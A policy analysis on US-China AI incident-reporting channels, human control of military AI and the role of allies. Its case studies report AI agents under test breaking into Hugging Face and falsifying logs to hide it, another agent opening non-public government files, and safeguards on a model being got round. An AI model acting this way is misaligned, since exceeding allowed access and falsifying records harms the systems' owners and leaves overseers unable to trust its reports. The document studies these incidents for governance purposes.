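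Ordinary notices should go from duty officer to duty officer, with deputies taking over if an incident spreads. Sisson thinks leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The two sides need to write that rule down beforehand, because a junior official with incomplete information will hesitate to wake a president.

Military accidents may need a different channel. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, recommends incident notification protocols as a confidence-building measure between the two countries. If a drone misidentifies a ship, the notice should go through a military line. If a commercial agent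 accidentally enters a military network, the notice could go through either the military line or the AI safety channel, and the simplest rule is to use both.

### What the message says, and how quickly

A first notice can fit on one page:

- what the system did, when, and to what kind of target;
- whether it is still running, and whether its operators can stop it;
- what the sender knows and what it only suspects;
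- whether the sender's government or armed forces had any part in it;
- what the other country can do to protect itself;
- who will answer questions, and when the next message will come.

Incident reports should leave out model weights, attack methods and unpatched flaws. The channel also has to allow for honest mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. A government relying on such logs could unknowingly send Beijing an inaccurate account.

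The channel should also carry questions. A government that discovers an intrusion could ask whether an AI system in the other country might be responsible, and the other government would agree to check with its laboratories and reply by a fixed time, even if it does not know the answer yet.

Deadlines have to start with the company, because most of the delay can occur before any official hears of the problem. One reasonable rule would give a company 24 hours to alert its government once it has good reason to suspect an incident, and the government another 24 hours to notify the other side. If a system is still out of control, the two steps together should take no more than two hours. Officials who receive these messages should have standing permission to acknowledge them immediately, because waiting for approval may leave the sender unsure whether the channel works.

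Authentication is harder now that AI can imitate voices and faces. A phone call from someone who sounds like Bessent is weak evidence that he is calling. Written messages with digital signatures are safer, and the receiver can confirm important ones through a second contact agreed in advance. The equipment should be separate from the ordinary internet, where the agent that caused the incident might still be active. Daily test messages would show that the line works and give both desks practice using it.

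### What follows a notice

The receiving country should be free to block or disconnect the intruding system immediately. It should also commit to asking for an explanation before it retaliates. Neither government would accept a strict ban on retaliation, but even a short pause gives engineers time to check whether the intrusion was an accident.

The sender then provides updates until the incident is over. Within about a month, the two sides should meet, with technical staff present, to review what happened and whether the notice arrived in time. These reviews would also help officials improve the reporting threshold by giving them real cases in which they had heard too much or too little.

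### A standing dialogue on risks and incidents

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written for the think tank IAPS shortly before the September summit, propose a permanent body to do this work. It would have four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own governance of AI;
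3. establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

A coordinating group, led by appointed representatives of each side, would oversee several subgroups. These would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover military and civilian matters. For military AI that operates physical systems such as drones or ships, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels.

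The proposal calls for introducing the body in phases. Definitions and routine exchanges can come first because they reveal little. Notification procedures depend on those definitions, and a post-incident review requires a reported incident. The risk is that the two governments stay in the first phase and could discuss terminology for years while the reporting channel goes unused. Each phase should therefore have an end date, and a basic emergency notice should be available from the start.

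It makes sense to include companies in reviewing incidents, because often only a company's engineers will know what its agent did. The case for including them in the group that sets the reporting threshold is weaker, because the threshold determines which of their failures become known abroad.

Godek and Elmgren take the structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from such arrangements that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue on shared risks going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic use in it. The maritime agreement meets these conditions fairly well. China has also already accepted it, whereas a design borrowed from the Cold War would invite the objection that China is not the Soviet Union.

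### How earlier channels performed

The first hotline between Washington and Moscow opened on 30 August 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, messages between the two leaders had sometimes taken many hours to arrive. The hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Text gave translators exact wording to work from and left a record. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour.

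An AI notice should explain an alarming event before the other government can misread it, much as President Lyndon Johnson did over the hotline to Moscow in June 1967. During the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told the Soviet Union that they were only going to investigate.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks and specified signals. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. These reviews continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. Dangerous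 encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

The American-Chinese agreement of 1998 is weaker because it created meetings but no rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing, and for hours American officials could not reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. The two sides held a special meeting under the agreement that September, long after the crisis was over. Dangerous encounters continued, partly because the governments disagree about whether foreign armed forces may gather intelligence off China's coast, a dispute that safety talks cannot resolve.

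China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed in Honolulu in April 2024, five months after Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts. The forum for preventing accidents was therefore closed for 20 months when accidents were more likely than usual.

The defence telephone link, agreed in 2008, has had similar trouble. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, complained that hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

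Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China by making the consequences easier to manage. That concern has some logic when the danger comes from patrols that Washington chooses to send. It applies less well to AI accidents, which neither government chooses and which can begin as easily in either country. Beijing can also send notices when it sees a reason to, as it did in September 2024, when it gave the United States some advance warning of a long-range missile test over the Pacific.

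These cases support only part of the IAPS design. The maritime agreement is a reasonable model for regular meetings, since it has lasted more than 25 years and resumed after being suspended. The Moscow hotline is a better model for the emergency line, because people staffed it at all hours and both governments kept it open through their worst disputes. The United States and China could therefore agree in writing that suspending the meetings does not suspend the line. China might ignore the promise in a crisis over Taiwan, but doing so would break a specific commitment, whereas cancelling a meeting is an ordinary diplomatic protest.

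### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

Two cases involving OpenAI show what a channel would have to cope with.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on an Australian government portal |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
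| 10 September | The Australian government learns about the portal, 84 days after the event |

The portal was part of a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the agent got into the portal during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that the company had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The attack on Hugging Face was much larger and involved nearly 700 agents.

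Suppose that the two governments had already agreed to notify each other whenever all of these conditions apply:

1. an AI system has acted outside the limits that its operators set;
2. it has entered or disrupted a computer system belonging to somebody else;
3. that system is in the other country, or many people in the other country depend on it.

Suppose too that the deadlines proposed above were in force, with 24 hours for the company and 24 for its government.

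The Hugging Face attack meets the first two conditions. It probably meets the third, because many Chinese developers publish and download models on the platform. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so Beijing would have received a notice by 22 July, nine days after the attack ended and six days after Hugging Face made it public. The faster deadline for a system still out of control would not have helped, since OpenAI did not know during the attack that the agents were its own.

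If the target had been a Chinese platform, the most dangerous period would have been the four days from 16 to 20 July, when the attack was public but its origin was not. Beijing might have spent those days assuming that an American intelligence agency was responsible. A channel only for admitting incidents would have gone unused, because nobody in Washington knew there was anything to admit. With a channel for questions, China could have asked about the attack on 16 July, and the American government could have told its laboratories to check their agents that day. Beijing would then have known that Washington was investigating, even if OpenAI had still needed until 20 July to find the answer.

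The Australian portal doesn't meet the third condition, because Australia is neither the United States nor China and Beijing had no need to know about the incident. If the agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's portal, a notice would have been due within two days of OpenAI having good reason to suspect it. The 84 days are counted from the entry itself, so some of that delay could have remained even under a strict reporting law if the company was slow to notice the entry.

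The outcome depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Hugging Face | Australian portal | A similar portal in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security event (the American proposal) | Depends on Washington's judgement | No | Depends on Washington's judgement |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Yes | No | Yes |
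| The three conditions above | Probably, but late | No | Yes |

A threshold based on serious harm would probably have missed all three cases, even though any government would want to know that a foreign AI agent had accessed its health ministry's files. This is a strong argument for making unauthorised access to government systems reportable, whatever the damage.

In 1962 Washington and Moscow had no fast way to send each other messages. In these two cases the delay came earlier, in finding out what had happened and telling somebody outside the company. A better line between Washington and Beijing would have saved minutes, while earlier detection and a reporting duty could have saved days or weeks. But both cases come from a single American company, so they don't show how quickly a Chinese laboratory would report to its own government.

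### Objections to the channel

Many in Washington will object that notices reveal weaknesses. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", CBS News reported. If the United States sent notice that an agent had broken into a well-defended network, Beijing would learn something about what American models can do, and also how long the laboratory took to detect the break-in.

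Most of that information would reach China anyway if the victim was Chinese, and the press has described the Hugging Face attack in more detail than a notice would need. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation could start with limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details. A notice would still give away information about incidents that would otherwise stay secret. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information, so a leak in the first year could do lasting damage.

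A notice can also be false, and agents that falsify logs would make the excuse of a runaway system easier to believe. The channel cannot prevent false notices, but it can make them harder to sustain. A written notice commits the sender to dates and a description of the system, which the victim can compare with its own records, and the sender would face further questions in the later review. A government might get away with one false notice, but nobody would keep believing it if it repeatedly reported accidents inside the other side's defence ministry.

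Governments may also use notices to assign blame. Beijing could publish an American notice as proof that American laboratories are reckless, and Washington could do the same to China. The agreement should state that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility and that neither side will publish one without the other's consent. The Soviet and American navies kept most of their complaints out of the newspapers, which probably helped their reviews survive. Confidentiality will be harder to maintain here because Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, as CNA noted, and a committee may well demand to see what the administration is telling China about American companies.

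The objection about companies is the hardest to answer. If laboratories don't have to report incidents to their own government, an American official can tell Beijing in good faith that nothing has happened while a company's lawyers are still discussing an incident. That would be worse than saying nothing, because Beijing would later think the official had lied.

A federal reporting law would largely solve the problem on the American side, but Trump's hostility to AI regulation makes one unlikely soon. In the meantime, the government could write a 24-hour reporting duty into its contracts with the leading laboratories and into their testing agreements with CAISI. That would cover the companies most likely to have a serious incident, though not a smaller developer or someone running a downloaded model. China can impose the duty by order, but Washington would have little way of knowing whether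 Chinese companies complied. Until both countries have such rules, each notice should state whether the company had a legal duty to report, so that the receiver can judge how much the sender probably knows.

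## Making a promise of human control over weapons checkable

If a military drone fires by mistake, its government can explain the mistake afterwards through a reporting channel. The American and Chinese leaders have reached two brief understandings on a separate question, whether a machine should be able to fire without a person's decision. The 2024 understanding, from Lima, is in writing and very narrow. Shenzhen produced a much wider one in 2026, but only an American official has described it.

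### What the leaders agreed

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In a separate sentence on other military uses of AI, they called for developing the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". Sullivan told reporters that the two governments had never before made such a statement about nuclear weapons (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point about human control, so each government can hold the other to a published text. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow.

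The account of the Shenzhen understanding comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the meeting. The Straits Times quotes two descriptions he gave of it. He first said that both leaders wanted people always to be "involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and that they did not want it to be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

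No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" but does not mention weapons. Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The clauses listed in Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) cover nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but not AI. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. No later text appears to have been published by early December.

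A text could still come from two processes. The Chinese readout says the two countries will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and the declaration with Putin promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, although The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it has no timetable. The action plan is more likely to produce a text, because Russia has resisted language on AI and nuclear weapons before. Until there is one, the Shenzhen understanding depends on the word of a treasury secretary, who has no command over military forces.

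### What the words could mean

A person can take part in a military decision without having much control over it. The table compares the two understandings on this point, although the Lima text applies only to nuclear weapons.

| What the person does | Human control over the decision? | Human involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence and chooses the action, with AI supplying some of the information | Yes | Yes |
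| Approves a machine's recommendation, with time and independent information to check it | Yes | Yes |
| Approves a recommendation within seconds, seeing only what the machine displays | Doubtful | Yes |
| Watches a machine that will act unless somebody stops it | Doubtful | Yes |
| Approves an operation, after which the machine chooses each target | Over the operation only | Yes |
| Tests and authorises the weapon months earlier | No | Arguably |

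The word "involved" therefore rules out very little. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Bessent's second version suggests that approving the whole operation would be enough, since it concerns only the launch.

Approving a machine's decisions under time pressure is a known danger. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile, and its operators had very little time to question that. A person was in charge throughout but had few ways to discover the error.

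"Major" is just as vague. It could refer to the number of weapons, the rank of the officer who approves, or the likely consequences. A single drone ramming a coastguard vessel is a minor operation by the first two measures, but it could start a war. Bessent's broader phrase, "any military decisions", would, if taken literally, forbid the automatic guns that both navies carry to shoot down incoming missiles, and neither navy will give those up.

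The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warning systems that inform the decision. A president who acted on a false AI warning would still have kept human control in the literal sense. The United States set itself a stricter standard in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which keeps a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

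A more useful promise might read: "A commander will approve each use of force by an unmanned system that could kill people or damage another country's vessels, aircraft or territory. The commander will know what the target is, have some information that did not come from the AI system, and be able to stop the attack. Automatic defence against incoming missiles is exempt." This wording would also have legal loopholes, but two officers could use it to discuss the same case.

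### American rules and programmes

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The directive allows such weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. The exceptions include some supervised defensive systems. An American commander can therefore comply with the directive without approving each shot.

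In June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the directive, in a memo that also told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for modest changes, but also says that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, the memo rescinded and replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. Unless the new policy has kept the prohibition, the clearest American statement on the subject is now a provision of the defence act for 2025, in which Congress made it policy to require human action in carrying out a nuclear order. Nothing suggests that the administration wants AI to launch nuclear weapons, but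 its negotiators should know which domestic rule to cite if a Chinese counterpart asks.

The US military's plans for conventional weapons involve looser human control. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure, that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present a person initiates them. The doctrine states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" and acknowledges that this calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide any. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This reply does not contradict the doctrine, because it describes only present practice.

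On 30 September, less than a week after Xi's state visit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it will be the military's twelfth combatant command. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each of the armed services would set up a component of it. A command for drones and military AI doesn't contradict the Shenzhen understanding, because its officers could still approve every attack. But it gives Chinese planners a reason to doubt American restraint, though its officers could later be the obvious people to answer their questions.

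The administration also resisted when Anthropic, a supplier, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful, AP reports. He may have objected to a company setting military policy more than to the limit itself. Even so, Beijing can point out that the United States refused an American company a limit close to the one that Bessent says it agreed with China.

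Some American officers see control differently. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing which targets to hit, provided people are confident it will use violence only where they intend. On this view, control comes from testing a weapon thoroughly before use. A well-tested machine may make fewer mistakes than a frightened operator. But this kind of control fits the last row of the table, and a Chinese negotiator cannot see the tests.

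### Chinese doctrine on faster decisions

China has published no known equivalent of the Pentagon's directive, so outsiders depend on white papers, military journals and statements at the United Nations. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions people must make, a warning that applies equally to American commanders.

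China also has strong reasons to keep people in charge. The Communist Party has always insisted on its own control of the army, and a weapon that behaves unexpectedly threatens that control. Chinese military writers have worried in print about unreliable systems and poor data. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards a posture of launching its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. That would leave its leaders minutes to judge whether the warning was real, and make any AI in the warning system far more important.

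China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, it described them as lethal, entirely free of human intervention during their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A drone with an off switch would fall outside this definition, though it could easily be an autonomous weapon under the American one. A joint promise to keep humans in control of "autonomous weapons" would therefore commit the two governments to different things.

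### Why nobody can simply inspect

Arms control agreements usually limit objects that inspectors can count, such as missiles and launchers, but a promise of human control concerns how a weapon makes decisions. A software update can, within hours, turn a drone that waits for an operator's approval into one that chooses its own targets, and satellite photographs wouldn't show the change.

Inspecting the software would not solve the problem. Neither military would allow it, because the code would help an enemy deceive or disable the weapon, and even a complete inspection would show only what was installed that day. Some behaviour is visible from outside, such as one operator running far more drones than a person could direct, or a craft continuing its mission under heavy jamming. But a craft that can navigate on its own may still be barred from firing without human approval.

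Records could help the two sides investigate an incident. Each armed force could store the sensor data and human orders from an attack and give the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. It would share the file itself only if an investigation were needed. This would make it hard to alter the record unnoticed, but it would not prove that the original was complete or truthful.

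Outsiders can also see more of American policy than of Chinese policy. Journalists found out about the American doctrine, Congress can question the officers who wrote it, and companies argue with the Pentagon in court. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill on human responsibility in defence systems. Congress has not passed it, but such a law would be harder to abandon quietly than a directive. China has nothing comparable that outsiders can observe. American sceptics can fairly conclude that a vague mutual promise would restrain the United States more than China, which is a reason to prefer promises about conduct that each side can observe for itself.

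### What the armed forces could still do

The easiest start is an exchange of doctrine, in which both sides answer the same written questions, such as whether an unmanned vessel may fire after losing contact with its operator, who can authorise that, and whether the answer changes if the vessel is attacked. The revised American targeting doctrine is unpublished but not classified, so the United States could probably share a summary without revealing secrets. Either side could lie, but it would risk being caught, because officers would later compare the answers with what they encounter at sea.

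The two sides would next need to agree on definitions, and examples will probably work better than general terms. Each side could take the same twenty hypothetical cases, from an automatic gun shooting down a missile to a drone choosing a radar station to bomb, and say what a human must decide in each. Any disagreements would show where they have not settled what the promise means.

Exercises on AI error would address the lack of concrete scenarios, identified by Liao, showing how such errors could start or widen a war. Officers could receive a false AI report that the other country was preparing to attack, and practise checking it against sources that do not use the same system. Each country could run the exercise alone, without revealing real attack plans, and then describe how long its officers took to suspect the AI and whom they wanted to call. For nuclear forces, the exercises might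 lead to a promise that no leader will act on a warning from AI alone.

Advance notice of tests of armed unmanned craft would help if it gave the area, the dates and the number of craft. Each side could use its own radar to check that the test took place where and when the other had said, and neither would have to reveal its software. Both armed forces would lose some secrecy, so they would probably accept notice only for large tests near foreign ships.

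Before the Beijing summit in May, Chinese analysts already expected the leaders to discuss communication channels on military AI risks and thought more detailed talks on the Lima understanding were possible, according to the South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet*. Defence officials should do this work, since they know the weapons and already meet under the maritime agreement. Bessent and He Lifeng could then present the results to the leaders.

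### Two unmanned vessels meet at sea

Procedures for encounters between unmanned craft are the most promising measure, because each side can watch whether the other follows them. An incident in December 2016 showed the need for such procedures, when a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. The rules that the two armed forces agreed in 2014 for encounters at sea and in the air were written for crewed ships and aircraft. The law of the sea also defines a warship partly by its having a crew, so the status of a vessel without one is in dispute.

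In one hypothetical case, an armed American surveillance vessel and a Chinese patrol vessel, both unmanned, are four nautical miles apart in the South China Sea at two in the morning. They are heading straight for each other at 12 knots each, so they will meet in ten minutes. The Chinese software is programmed to block foreign craft, and the American software is programmed to continue on its route and defend the vessel.

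After three minutes, with the vessels 2.8 miles apart, radio interference cuts both off from their operators. Each turns slightly to keep the other in front of its sensors and classifies the other's turn as a threat. At close range, the American vessel opens fire. Nobody ordered the shot, but the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would have been of no use. Washington could say that a human was involved because a commander had approved the patrol, and it could also deny that a single burst of gunfire was a major military action.

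Now suppose that the two navies had agreed on five rules for peacetime:

1. An unmanned vessel broadcasts its nationality, the fact that it has no crew, and a way to reach its operator.
2. Vessels meeting head-on both turn to the right, as ships with crews already must, and pass at least one mile apart.
3. A vessel that loses contact with its operator slows to three knots and cannot fire.
4. Neither side boards, tows or rams the other's vessel.
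5. Both operators keep their records and call each other's duty officer.

The vessels identify themselves at four miles and begin to turn. When contact fails, they slow down. Even if neither had turned, they would be closing at six knots, and the remaining 2.8 miles would take 28 minutes instead of the seven it would have taken at their earlier speed. This gives the operators time to restore contact or send a crewed ship. Each navy can see on radar whether the other's vessel turned and slowed, without knowing anything about its code. Neither can see the lock on the other's weapons, but repeated encounters without gunfire would provide some evidence that it works.

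Commanders will object that the third rule rewards jamming, since an enemy could disarm a vessel by cutting its radio link. The rules should therefore apply only in peacetime, and the fourth rule has to protect a vessel that has stopped. China may object that agreed procedures would make American surveillance near its coast seem legitimate, so the text should state that it does not settle where either side may operate. These measures do not fully resolve either objection, and in a crisis over Taiwan the two sides might disagree about whether it was still peacetime.

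### The wider norms

Other governments have spent several years writing principles for military AI, mostly through two efforts. The United States first presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also began in February 2023, in the Netherlands.

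| Text | United States | China | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 governments in all |
| Political Declaration, February and November 2023 | Drafted and endorsed | Did not endorse | More than 50 governments, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | About 60 governments in all |
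| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 of the 85 governments present, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea |

None of these texts is binding, and Russia did not join any of them. The Political Declaration is the most practical. Under it, governments should review weapons for legality, give senior officials oversight of the most consequential uses, train operators to understand a system's limits, test systems throughout their service, and be able to switch off those that behave unexpectedly. The February 2023 version also included a clause on keeping decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, but the drafters dropped it before November. Biden later obtained a commitment to such control from Xi in Lima.

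By 2026 the trend was poor. The Trump administration does not seem to have formally withdrawn from the Political Declaration, but it declined to sign the newest text in A Coruña. That left the United States, which had once led the effort, outside the agreement along with China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go further and called in November for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). The United States opposes such a treaty, and China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons would exempt most of those either country is likely to build.

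These texts could help negotiators put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, though they provide no way to verify it. China accepted the general principles in The Hague, and the United States drafted the Political Declaration's measures on training, testing and switching weapons off. Negotiators could borrow those measures without asking China to join an American declaration. Allied navies have a direct interest in the result because their ships sail in the same waters, and an unmanned Chinese vessel would have no duty to follow rules agreed only with the United States when it met a Japanese or Australian vessel.

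## Deciding what role allies should have

Allied navies are not alone in having a stake in what Washington and Beijing agree. Many AI incidents and tests of dangerous models concern the allies too, and since they have no seat in the dialogue, Washington has to decide how to involve them. It has three main options:

- Allies first. Washington and the allies agree on a common position, which Washington then takes to Beijing.
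- Two powers first. Washington and Beijing negotiate, and Washington tells the allies what they have agreed.
- One table. The allies, the United States and China negotiate together, as they did at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

### Who argues for what

The argument for working with allies first is that the United States is weaker alone. In October 2024 Aspen Digital, an American policy programme, and the British institute Chatham House brought together more than 50 policymakers and experts in London and Washington. The Washington group agreed that the United States must not approach AI competition with China in isolation. It recommended equal partnerships, partly through the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich democracies. The participants focused more on competition than on security talks, so their advice applies only loosely to negotiations with Beijing.

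Camp and Bachman (2025) treat allies more as a fallback. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they suggest turning to Britain and Japan if rivalry makes work with China impossible.

Washington currently puts talks between the two powers first. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published a few months after the Woodside summit, argues for a narrow channel on a few problems that the two governments can solve, warning that it could otherwise become another place for airing grievances. But it concedes that technical standards, such as labels for AI-generated content, do little if countries adopt them one at a time. A companion piece, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, expects Washington to work with allies in parallel.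 Even supporters of direct talks with Beijing therefore want allies involved, and the disagreement is largely about when to include them.

Britain tried bringing China and America's allies into the same talks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the summit at Bletchley Park and kept the invitation open when his predecessor, Liz Truss, publicly urged him to withdraw it. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. On the second day, a smaller group without China, made up mostly of American allies, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

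China and the United States both attended later summits but did not sign the same statements. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Beijing would prefer to hold talks among a larger group of countries at the United Nations, while American officials under Biden concentrated on the G7, to which China does not belong, as China-US Focus noted in 2024.

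### What allies bring

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines and memory chips that the AI industry cannot easily replace. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also cites Australia's critical minerals and Singapore's role as the centre of Southeast Asia's computing network. Each government licenses its own exports, so the United States cannot credibly make offers or threats involving Dutch machines unless the Dutch government agrees.

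This strength has limits. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, counts ASML's hold on chip-printing machines as a European asset but argues that Europe bargains poorly because it lacks a cohesive semiconductor policy. China also has a strong position further up the supply chain. It is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard.

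Allied testers can tell American negotiators whether a proposed measurement would work, and allied intelligence services can help judge whether China is keeping a promise. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share much of their intelligence with the United States, and Japan and South Korea watch Chinese forces from close by. But negotiators can rarely use this intelligence openly, because quoting it may expose the source.

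Allies also have votes in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards companies write into contracts around the world. Each national body has one vote, so the United States and China together have two. A draft standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A test agreed between the United States and China could not become an ISO standard without other countries' support, and a moderately large group of allies could block it.

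### What allies fear

Allies have long had reason to fear that the United States and China will make a deal without consulting them. In July 1971, President Richard Nixon announced on television that he would visit China. Japan had followed Washington's policy of isolating Beijing for two decades, but its prime minister, Eisaku Satō, learned of the visit only minutes before the broadcast.

Taiwan has the most to lose from such a bargain, because a Chinese negotiator could offer cooperation on AI in return for fewer American arms sales to the island. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taipei that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about those sales, but the assurance is not a treaty. The published results of the AI dialogue include no such trade. The worry persists because the dialogue is part of a wider negotiation in which almost anything could become a concession. Japan, South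 Korea and the Netherlands have a similar worry about chips, since their companies gave up sales to China to support controls that Washington could later loosen in return for concessions of its own choosing.

The fear of losing access to American models came true in June 2026. On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners who defend computer systems. That Friday afternoon the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off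 for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter.

Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintained that weaker models could find the same software flaws, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for allies, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

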